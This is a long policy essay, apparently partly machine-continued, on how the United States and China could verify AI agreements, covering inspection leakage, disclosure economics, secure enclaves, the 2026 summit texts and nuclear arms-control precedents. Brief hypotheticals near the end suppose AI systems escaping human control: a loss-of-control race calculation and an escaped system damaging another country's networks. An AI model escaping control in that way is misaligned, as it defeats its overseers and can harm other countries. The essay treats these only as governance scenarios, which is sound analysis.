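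Their rules leave out technologies that only improve other weapons, which probably excludes most AI. A finished AI model would score badly on both scales, which puts it in the dead zone with cyber weapons. It has no size or shape that an observer could recognize, and armies and companies use the same chips and training methods. An army can also convert a civilian model by giving it new instructions or a little extra training. AI has many uses, and each additional copy of a model costs almost nothing.

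A large training cluster's size and power use make it easier to recognize. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places such clusters between missile silos, which are easy to identify, and biotechnology, where the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. An agreement that limited the size of all training runs could help, because inspectors would not have to tell military runs from civilian ones. They would still have to tell training from answering customers' questions, in buildings full of unrelated secrets. At best, such a limit would put AI in the same category as warships and aircraft.

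A technology can move from one cell to another. Rockets became easier to control in the 1970s, when military silos looked very different from civilian launch sites. Satellites became harder to control as they took on more uses. Engineers could make AI easier to control by building clusters as the small pods with slow connections described earlier.

### What each check could expose

The secrets at risk depend on the method:

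| Check | What else it could reveal | How a rival could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Company audit | Test methods, failed tests, a model's size and design | Copy the methods or attack the model's weak points |
| Compute records | Dates of training runs, shortages of chips or power | Time its own releases or buy up scarce parts |
| Network taps | Customers' data, business secrets | Win over the customers or copy products |
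| Power readings | Busy periods, breakdowns | Estimate when the next model will arrive |
| Site visits | Military projects, security arrangements | Plan sabotage or an attack |

Tinfoil (2026), a vendor with a commercial interest in confidential computing, says that developers can consider even the size of a model's files highly sensitive. A competitor could use the file size to estimate how many numbers the model contains and how much it costs to run.

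Daley worries more about what a rival could learn by combining sources. Combined with satellite images, hiring records and research papers, even a seemingly harmless list of outages might show how quickly a country could gather computing power in an emergency. The rival can also keep the data and analyze it again in a few years with better AI, so the inspected side has to guess what future systems will be able to infer from it.

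### How small answers add up

Information theory can measure a leak in bits. If a rival thinks *n* possibilities are equally likely, learning which one is true gives it log₂ *n* bits of information. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) uses a related measure, based on the number of candidates that remain, to score how much personal information language models reveal.

Suppose a rival thinks a developer's latest training run is equally likely to fall in any of 16 size bands between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, where the top of each band is about 1.8 times the bottom. Learning the band gives the rival four bits of information, because 2^4 is 16. Learning only whether the run was above 10^25 FLOP gives it one bit, because that reduces the possible bands from 16 to eight.

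But four such answers reveal the band if the rival can move the threshold each time:

| Was the run above this size? | Answer | Bands left |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Yes | 8 |
| 10^26 FLOP | No | 4 |
| 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | 2 |
| 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP | No | 1 |

An agreement can prevent this by fixing one threshold for each run in advance. Repeating the check on the same run then reveals nothing new. It also helps if most runs are well within the limit. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, 12 of the 16 bands fall within it, so learning that a run complied gives the rival only about 0.4 bits of information. The problem returns if governments lower the limit as algorithms improve and let inspectors apply each new limit to old runs.

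The number of bits leaked does not measure the harm a leak does. If the rival's own largest run was 10^25 FLOP, it learns from the first answer alone that it is behind. In some of the race models described earlier, that knowledge would be enough to make the rival take more risks.

Long exchanges can disclose too much even when every answer is accurate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) finds that disclosure can build up over a transcript while the accuracy of the final decision hardly changes. It suggests shorter exchanges and less precise reporting as possible remedies, but warns that each could also affect whether the decision is correct. Ending an exchange early can also reveal information.

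### When silence counts as an answer

A developer that declines the check to avoid leaks may still give its rival a reason to be suspicious. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analyzed what happens when people can prove favorable facts about themselves or their products. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) credits them with the idea that an audience should be skeptical of silence.

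Suppose ten developers each have a different whole-number safety score from 1 to 10. Each can prove its score at no cost, nobody can fake one, and all want to look as safe as possible. If everyone stays silent, outsiders assume that each developer is average, at 5.5. The five with scores of 6 or more therefore gain by publishing. Outsiders then know that the silent developers average 3, so those with 4 and 5 publish as well. The remaining three average 2, so the developer with 3 publishes, followed by the one with 2. Only the worst developer stays silent, and everyone can work out its score.

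Economists call this unraveling. Nobody ordered the developers to publish, but nine of them had to in order to avoid looking worse than they were. Standing information can unravel in the same way. If some developers prove their training runs were below 10^25 FLOP, outsiders will suspect the others' runs were above it.

Unraveling stops early if publishing evidence puts a developer at a disadvantage, perhaps by exposing trade secrets. If the disadvantage is equivalent to losing two points, developers with scores up to 5 stay silent. Unraveling also stops early if outsiders don't know who has evidence. If half the developers at every score had never run the test, those with scores up to 4 could hide among them, and outsiders should rate a silent developer at about 4.6.

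The audience also has to notice what is missing, and *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* cites research suggesting that people are not skeptical enough. Everyone has to agree on what counts as good news, too. Evidence that a model is exceptionally good at hacking might impress investors but alarm regulators, so a company that withholds its hacking results could be trying to avoid either disappointing investors or alarming regulators.

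Outsiders can draw the wrong conclusion when they misjudge how much a state would have to reveal to prove a claim. American leaders reasoned that Iraq would open itself to inspection if it had no banned weapons, and overlooked the other secrets that inspection could expose. Anthropic's redactions in METR's November assessment are similarly ambiguous, since a company would remove trade secrets whether or not it had bad news to hide.

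Staying silent does not keep a fact hidden if someone else has the evidence. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) analyzes two parties with opposed interests who can both prove the truth for free. Whatever the truth is, one of them benefits from revealing it. AI companies are partly in this position because they can test each other's public models, but they have no comparable evidence about each other's internal work.

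### Could better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that attempts to solve these problems can make one another worse. He imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size in advance. Its purpose is to give each side warning of what the other is doing, and both may go on developing AI. He thinks such an agreement could get caught in a loop:

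1. One government fears that inspectors will learn too much, so it restricts their access.
2. With less access, the other government is less sure that its rival is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more access, which revives the fear of spying.

Daley draws on the failed 1963 attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Soviet Union and the United States discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt was acceptable, not technical calculations. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspections.

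Opponents of a full ban could also point out that a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Daley expects critics of an AI agreement to argue similarly, presenting every imaginable way to hide a training run as proof that the agreement is useless.

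Better AI could speed up this loop because it improves both inspection and spying. In the earlier example with open sites, better analysis might double how much each site adds to the chance of detection, so two sites would be enough instead of four. But if it also tripled the value of what the monitoring state learned at each site, that state would do better to attack once two were open. A deal that worked with the weaker technology would then be impossible.

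Daley does not show that this loop has ever been completed in AI, and the INF negotiators escaped a similar one by narrowing the inspections and accepting some doubt. Baker is also more hopeful, concluding that with early preparation, hardware-based checks on large training runs would mostly face problems that nuclear negotiators successfully addressed, including secrecy. However, those negotiators had less reason to fear that old inspection data would reveal more every year.

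Daley's main remedy is filterability. A filterable check separates the answer on compliance from everything else the inspectors could learn, and lets the inspected party confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Designers would have to state what each device can reveal, then test the device against repeated questions and combinations of data. Daley mentions a study that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but cautions that it does not show that a whole system would be filterable when facing a hostile state.

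*Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* points out that such tests can find leaks but cannot prove there are none, because a stronger attack may always exist. It also warns that attestation shows only which program ran, and that program may have applied the wrong rules about what to disclose. The inspected party would therefore need to examine those rules itself.

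*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China each run their own verification effort, and that the treaty's technical body not filter the information that supports these efforts. This would give each government less reason to suspect the technical body of hiding violations, but more reason to worry about what the other government was learning.

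Daley also wants a trusted panel to test possible ways of cheating before politicians argue about them. The panel would publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are, but keep the methods secret so that its work doesn't teach anyone how to cheat.

### Ways to reveal less

A trusted intermediary could see everything and report only whether the prover complied. *Market tallies* (2026) shows how short such a report can be. In a market with ten buyers and ten sellers, where each side has three types of trader, a full count of the types has 4,356 possible values, but a summary with three possible values is enough to expose any one trader who lies about its type. The organizer may still need to see the full count, so the traders have to trust it.

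Rival states seldom trust an intermediary to inspect for them. Coe and Vaynman note that a state may suspect the intermediary of bias, or fear that an adversary will infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. *Who Watches?*, a short research project by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues from April 2026, examined who carries out inspections under 31 arms control agreements. In 58 of the 61 inspection mechanisms between two countries, the countries inspected each other directly.

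A computer program might be easier to trust than a human inspector because, as Harack observes, a program can forget what it has seen. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI and Google tested this approach on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI wanted to ask the model unused safety questions without showing them to Google, and Google wanted to keep the model's weights secret. After both had approved the code, the encrypted questions and weights went into a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The enclave was Google's, so a rival that distrusted Google's hardware would want further assurance.

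*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) puts an AI auditor inside the enclave, where it reads private files and answers outsiders' yes-or-no questions about them. Rowstron had it check five properties of software projects, such as whether the code implemented the system described in a published paper. An outsider with unlimited questions could still learn a great deal, as in the 16-band example. Twenty well-chosen questions can distinguish more than a million possibilities. The parties would have to agree on the questions, or at least on how many each side may ask.

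It may be safer not to collect secret information at all. Radiation measurements can identify a warhead, but they contain so much data that it is hard to prove they hold nothing sensitive. An information barrier shows inspectors only the result, so both sides have to trust the barrier's electronics. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) proposes masking the sensitive information physically, so that nobody has to authenticate digital hardware. The closest equivalent for AI is inspecting the wiring between pods, because it carries no record of what the chips computed.

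Delay makes leaked information less useful, since a competitor gains little from a two-year-old training schedule. But a verifier needs to hear about cheating quickly. The prover could report a pass or fail at once and release the supporting records a year later. It would hand over hashes of the records at the start so that it could not rewrite them in the meantime.

Zero-knowledge proofs show that a claim is true without revealing the evidence, but the scheme in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) would still disclose outages, model updates and upper bounds on a model's size.

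A single threshold fixed in advance looks like the easiest of these remedies to adopt, because it needs no new technology. It works much better for claims about the size of a training run than for claims that a company takes its safety tests seriously, which an auditor can judge only by reading the records.

### When the rivals sell to the same customers

Antitrust law gives companies a reason to limit what they learn from each other, because it protects customers from companies that coordinate when they should compete. A developer that knew its rivals would release nothing before the summer could raise its prices or delay its own release. Courts in the United States have not accepted safety as an excuse for coordination, as Brundage and colleagues warned in 2020.

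American regulators once treated some of the remedies above as safeguards. In 1996, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued guidance on health care providers exchanging price and cost information. The agencies would not normally object if a third party ran the exchange, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than a quarter. Both agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, so companies can no longer rely on those conditions for protection.

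Publishing only averages would do little to protect the leading AI developers' secrets, because there are so few of them. If an auditor publishes the average computing budget of two companies, each can work out the other's. With three companies, each learns the total for the other two. Rivals would learn much less about future products from a report on whether each company ran its promised safety tests. An agreement to slow development together raises a separate legal problem, because competitors would be jointly restricting what they offer customers even if they exchanged no secrets.

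A company can reduce the risk of revealing other information by giving its evidence to a regulator instead of a competitor. Two governments have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on limits to what each may learn.

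## How far have the United States and China got?

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the American side, they had also agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. They have not announced any way of checking on each other.

### Two accounts of one agreement

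The talks grew out of President Trump's summit with President Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* ranks them among its most important results. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports.

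Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). Each government instead published its own list of what the two had settled. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI, which differ in small ways:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
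|---|---|---|
| Talks | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides agreed to establish an AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews.com treats the two as synonyms, but Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, says "SI" is the administration's name for advanced AI. If an ordinary trading program caused a financial panic, the Chinese text would cover it and the American text might not. This difference hardly matters for a conversation, but two governments that wanted to limit AI would have to agree on what they were limiting before either could check the other's compliance.

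In both texts, the purpose of the talks is "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Neither passage limits what anyone may build or provides for inspections, shared records or tests. According to an Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs. But the report also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, who thought the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management could make the relationship more durable.

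The next exchange was the only promise with a deadline. It was still due on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and neither government is known to have published any results since. Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence when they met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails but did not discuss a definition of superintelligence. It is unclear whether either government counts that conversation as the promised exchange.

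Bessent has described a more useful agenda than the one in the September texts. In a speech on November 10, he said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). If the two governments agreed on what a proper assessment involves, each could at least make a precise claim about its own companies.

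Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on September 28 that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### A promise about military AI

The two countries reached their most ambitious understanding so far in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

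Faisal quotes Bessent more fully, and the quotation contains two rules. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes. The second is narrower: SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Only the second rule would allow a drone to choose and attack a single truck on its own.

A rival would struggle to check either rule. A drone looks the same from outside whether or not an operator approves each strike, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight. Even records of every approval would not show whether the operator had thought about the decision or just pressed a button. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

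It has a close precedent in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, also without a way to check. Promises with no means of verification are common in arms control. Such a promise can be useful if neither side wants to break it, but it offers little protection if one side does. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly running a huge biological weapons program.

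### What people at AI companies asked for

Many people who build advanced AI want their governments to prepare for something more demanding. On July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Their single request was that the US government support work on tools that would let humanity deliberately pace automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies support the letter.

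The signatories asked for the means to slow down, which is easier to support than a slowdown. Someone who thinks AI research should continue at full speed could still want the option of stopping. The signatories know better than most people how fast the research is moving. But they work for companies that would benefit if everyone else had to slow down too, and a government might reasonably ask whether they would sign a letter that restrained only their own employer.

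Amodo, which builds verification equipment, argues that the tools would let the United States and China pace their research without naively trusting each other. Vice President JD Vance described the situation without them when an interviewer asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses his answer to illustrate the assurance dilemma, which resembles the assurance game described earlier.

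The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wanted Trump and Xi to take up the subject in September and issue a joint statement. The governments issued separate texts, and neither passage on AI mentions pacing or the tools for it. IFP still sees an opening in the talks and recommends that the United States use them to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical capacity for verification together.

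### Which agreements could the two countries verify?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the most thorough answer. Its 27 authors include Miles Brundage, Aaron Scher, Onni Aarne, Corin Katzke and Ben Bucknall, who also wrote several of the proposals and studies described earlier. The field is small, and because these works share authors, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it might seem.

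Harack and colleagues wanted conclusions that would survive changes in technology and politics, so they made four assumptions that would make verification harder:

- Developers can train a large model across many distant data centers with little loss of efficiency, so verifiers have to cover small sites as well as large ones.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so a given amount of computing power may soon produce a much more capable model.
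- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- A future treaty might have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

The third and fourth assumptions create the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in older arms control. A treaty that exempted military data centers would avoid much of this conflict but would let a government do its forbidden training there.

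Harack and colleagues then sorted possible agreements into five families and judged whether states could verify an example of each:

| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
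| Pool resources | Combining resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for computation in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" concern what happens after a transfer. A state that sends chips abroad can confirm that they arrived, but it has to accept some risk that the recipient will use them against it. Pooling is easier to verify because the members of a joint institution normally see what it does with their contributions. Harack and colleagues cite the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries set up in 1951 to place two industries essential for war under common control.

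The 2026 understandings fit into this table. The dialogue falls under sharing knowledge of risks, which states can do today. The incident channel is a modest start on preparing for emergencies. The promise about military AI falls under weapons, where Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification even after years of work. Trump and Xi have therefore made their firmest commitment where they will find it hardest to check each other. They have made no commitment on data centers, where five years of effort could make the most difference.

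This follows from the report's three main findings. First, states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, although some agreements would need large investments in equipment. Second, detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas, especially weapons, face technical and political barriers that may prevent agreement. Third, starting research and policy work now can make later agreements cheaper and safer.

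### What has to exist first

Harack and colleagues describe a two-part scheme for rules about data centers. Engineers would have to build simple devices that only gather evidence, and install them in the data centers that the agreement covers. The two states would also need a data center that both had verified, possibly on neutral ground, where they could run computations on secret records and learn only the agreed result. Without such a center, each side would have to trust the other's computers whenever it checked a record too sensitive to read.

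Like Brundage and colleagues in 2020, they chose to build verification around chips, which are harder to copy and hide than data and algorithms. Satellites and spies seldom show what the chips are computing, so the inspected state has to cooperate.

Harack and colleagues answer the suspicion that digital evidence is inherently weak by pointing out that cryptography already verifies countless Internet connections. The comparison is limited because an AI verifier has to know what happens inside a building that belongs to the other side. A web browser can confirm that it has reached a bank's real website, but it cannot check what the bank does with the customer's data afterward.

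They also advise states to introduce verification gradually and to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A company that puts a training cluster on a military base makes it harder for its government to admit inspectors later. Construction decisions made now for reasons unrelated to diplomacy could rule out some agreements for years.

The report's assumptions are pessimistic about almost everything except how much effort will be made. Its "yes" for data centers depends on five years of serious work, which would have ended in 2030 if it had begun when the report came out in July 2025. As of late 2026, the known tests of such equipment are a pilot on one rack of chips and a planned test on two servers. Neither government has announced a program on the scale the report assumes, so the five years have arguably not started.

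### A paper with authors from both sides

On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that organizes international dialogues on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper's twelve authors include American, Chinese and European researchers. It shows that experts from the rival countries can at least agree on how to describe the problem, though they do not speak for their governments.

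They first draw lessons from past cooperation, then examine how to turn a goal into a checkable claim. "Develop AI safely" is a goal that both governments could endorse tomorrow, while "test every model for the ability to design a pathogen before releasing it" is a claim that someone could check. Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to checking such claims, which they consider complementary:

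- **Oversight.** People and institutions examine what a developer does. An auditor could read the test records and interview the staff who ran the tests.
- **Proof.** The developer supplies evidence whose truth does not depend on its honesty. It could give a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the recorded test results.
- **Infrastructure.** Verifiers observe the chips and data centers. They could look for computing time that the developer's declared work does not explain.

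A verifier checking the pathogen claim might want all three. A cryptographic proof could tie the results to the model, but it wouldn't show whether the test was any good. A human expert could judge that. Neither the proof nor the expert would reveal a second, untested model in another building, but an account of the chips might.

Shih and colleagues also want both countries to trust the research behind these methods. If engineers from both countries designed and attacked a monitoring device together, each side would know its weaknesses from the start. The same knowledge could help either side cheat, so joint work is best suited to devices that remain secure when everyone knows how they work. American restrictions on chip exports could also limit which hardware the teams may share. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

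Some Chinese experts make similar arguments at home. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong makes recommendations much like those an American auditor might make. Dong calls for rigorous evaluation of a model's most troubling abilities before release, and for tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Dong thinks developers should not be the only ones to hold these records.

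### From three or seven inspections to a shared experiment

An article in War on the Rocks says anyone designing verifiable limits on AI must study the failed 1963 talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on a full nuclear test ban. The two sides disagreed over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year, partly because of a misunderstanding. Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three in December 1962, believing that an American negotiator had already named a similar number. The negotiator denied it, and President Kennedy's government first wanted eight to ten, then came down to seven.

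The two countries continued to test underground for more than a quarter of a century. Meanwhile, scientists did much of the work that the diplomats had needed. In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with seismologists from both sides of the Cold War. The group had to design a worldwide system for exchanging earthquake data but was not to judge whether it would be good enough for a treaty. This limit let the scientists work together while their governments disagreed. They ran worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991, and their design became the basis for the monitoring network of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

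The superpowers had also signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they did not ratify it for years. American officials suspected the Soviets of exceeding the limit, partly because Soviet explosions produced strong seismic waves. Many seismologists replied that the rock under the main Soviet test site carried waves better than the rock in Nevada, so the same bomb would produce a stronger seismic signal there.

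In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a nuclear device at its own test site while scientists from the other country measured the size of the explosion. The American team put a cable in a hole near the bomb and worked out the size from how fast the spreading shock wave crushed the cable. Both sides could compare this result with the seismic readings. In 1990 they agreed on new verification rules, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty finally came into force.

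A similar experiment with AI would be cheap by comparison. Each country could run a declared job on a few hundred chips while the other's engineers monitored it with their own equipment. In some trials, the host could secretly train a second model to see whether the visitors noticed. After 100 trials, both governments would have measured how often the monitoring missed violations and how often it raised false alarms, which nobody has done yet. Neither would have to limit its AI development or open a sensitive building.

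Private researchers, such as those working with the Safe AI Forum, could even start this work before governments do. In 1986, two years before the official experiment, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences installed seismometers near the Soviet test site.

But good verification does not guarantee a treaty. The monitoring network for the 1996 nuclear test ban has detected all of North Korea's nuclear tests, yet the treaty has never come into force. The United States and China have both signed it but not ratified it.

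### Borrowing from nuclear inspectors

The IAEA's nuclear inspectors are another source of experience, and most of their tools have a rough counterpart for AI:

| IAEA tool | What it can show | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Material accounts | Whether uranium or plutonium is missing | Chip registers |
| Seals and cameras | Whether anyone moved material between visits | Tamper-evident enclosures, cameras at data center exits |
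| Short-notice visits | Whether a suspicious building hides nuclear work | Surprise inspections |
| Environmental samples | Whether undeclared work took place in the past | None |

The lack of an AI equivalent to nuclear environmental sampling could matter a great deal. In 2003, IAEA inspectors found particles of enriched uranium in a workshop in Iran, even though Iran had renovated the building before letting them take samples. A finished training run leaves no similar physical trace. If a developer trained a model on unregistered chips and then wiped them, an inspector who arrived a month later might find nothing, so verifiers of an AI agreement would need to install their equipment before the run.

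The agency also bases its inspection schedule on how long a country would need to turn the material into a bomb. It aims to notice missing plutonium within about a month. The largest data centers could finish a forbidden training run in days, so AI inspections would have to be nearly continuous.

### Can a treaty limit a whole industry?

Critics of AI arms control point out that most successful treaties limited objects that armies owned and inspectors could count. AI is a general-purpose industry. The same data center may serve hospitals, banks and the army at once, so limiting it would burden far more than the military.

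The chemical industry is also enormous and mostly peaceful, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has covered it since 1997. International inspectors have visited commercial plants thousands of times. The host can protect trade secrets by covering equipment or restricting access to part of a site, provided it shows compliance in another way. However, no country has ever used the treaty's strongest tool, the right to demand a surprise inspection of a suspected violator.

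Inspectors of chemical plants can also work from a list of dangerous substances. Nobody has an equivalent list for AI, because a model that finds flaws in software can help repair or exploit them. This is a strong objection to treaties about what models may do, but a weaker one to a limit on the size of all training runs. The Oxford report's different verdicts on data centers and weapons reflect the same distinction.

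### Who would gain from a limit?

Some Americans suspect that China would welcome a limit because it is behind. China's large data center at Horinger has only about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. If both countries stopped at the same level, the United States would give up its lead and China would gain time to catch up.

Chinese officials have reasons for suspicion too. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen summit. An agreement that left those restrictions in place could look like another way to keep China behind. If China merely registered its chips, Washington would learn how well the restrictions were working.

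Both worries can be justified, but they apply to different agreements. A common cap on training runs would mainly restrict the United States, which is better able to exceed it, while a freeze on new chips would mainly disadvantage China because it has fewer. Negotiators could combine the two or set unequal limits. In 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan limited their battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3, which preserved much of the existing order. The agreement lasted for over a decade, until Japan would no longer accept the smaller share.

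A harder case is a leader that expects to win outright and keep a monopoly for good. It seems to have no reason to sign anything. Whether this is right depends on how much the leader fears its own system, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that the winner of the race has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI. Winning safely is worth 1, a rival's safe victory is worth 0, and a loss of control costs both sides *C*. A leader with an 80% chance of winning then values the race at

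0.8 × 0.9 − 0.1*C* = 0.72 − 0.1*C*.

An agreement that removed the danger and gave the leader half of the benefits would be worth 0.5. The leader would prefer it if *C* were above 2.2, meaning that losing control was more than 2.2 times as bad as winning safely was good. The table gives this threshold for other cases:

| Leader's share under the agreement | Leader 80% likely to win | Leader certain to win |
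|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 4 |
| 65% | 0.7 | 2.5 |

Even a leader that is certain to win might therefore join if it considers losing control bad enough. A larger share for the leader would make joining more attractive. The laggard should accept the remaining 35%, since racing is worth at most 0.18 to a country with a 20% chance of winning. These figures depend on both sides keeping the agreement, so they show only that a bargain could exist if verification worked.

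Leaders can also overestimate how long a monopoly will last. After the Second World War, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American atomic bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, but it took four. In 1946, while it still had its monopoly, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were in place. If a country waits until it is far ahead to offer a deal, its rival may no longer believe the offer.

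### Bargains that need less trust

Asia Society expects several layers of smaller arrangements between the United States and China rather than one large arms control treaty. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), Shlomit Wagman of the Harvard Kennedy School proposes an agreement that would not require trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The warning signs look achievable, but the brakes are much harder. No authority can enforce them against either country, so each would have to rely on threatening to resume racing.

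The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, favors limited sharing of information about emerging threats and the best ways to detect and reduce dangerous abilities. It suggests the two countries compare how they test whether a model can discover new pathogens or escape human control. Each has a selfish reason to help, since an engineered disease or an escaped AI system could spread from one country to the other. They would have to choose carefully what to share, because a detailed test of a model's ability to design pathogens could also serve as instructions for designing them.

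Mutual warning requires even less, and it has a good precedent. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. The agreement didn't limit weapons or provide for inspections, but it specified what kind of event required a message, which the public statements on the AI channel do not. EconoTimes adds that nobody has said who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert.

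A warning can be useful even if the recipient does not trust the sender. Suppose an American AI system damages Chinese networks, and China initially sees a 10% chance that the damage is a deliberate attack. Suppose also that the United States would send a warning in 80% of accidents and, as a cover story, in 40% of attacks. China's estimate of the chance of an attack would then fall to about 5% if it received a warning and rise to 25% if it did not. The warning is informative because it helps the victim defend itself, which gives a real attacker a reason not to send one.

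China could also check part of the warning on its own networks, without sending anyone to the United States. But admitting that a system had escaped would still reveal that the system was capable of it. A channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the US defense secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.
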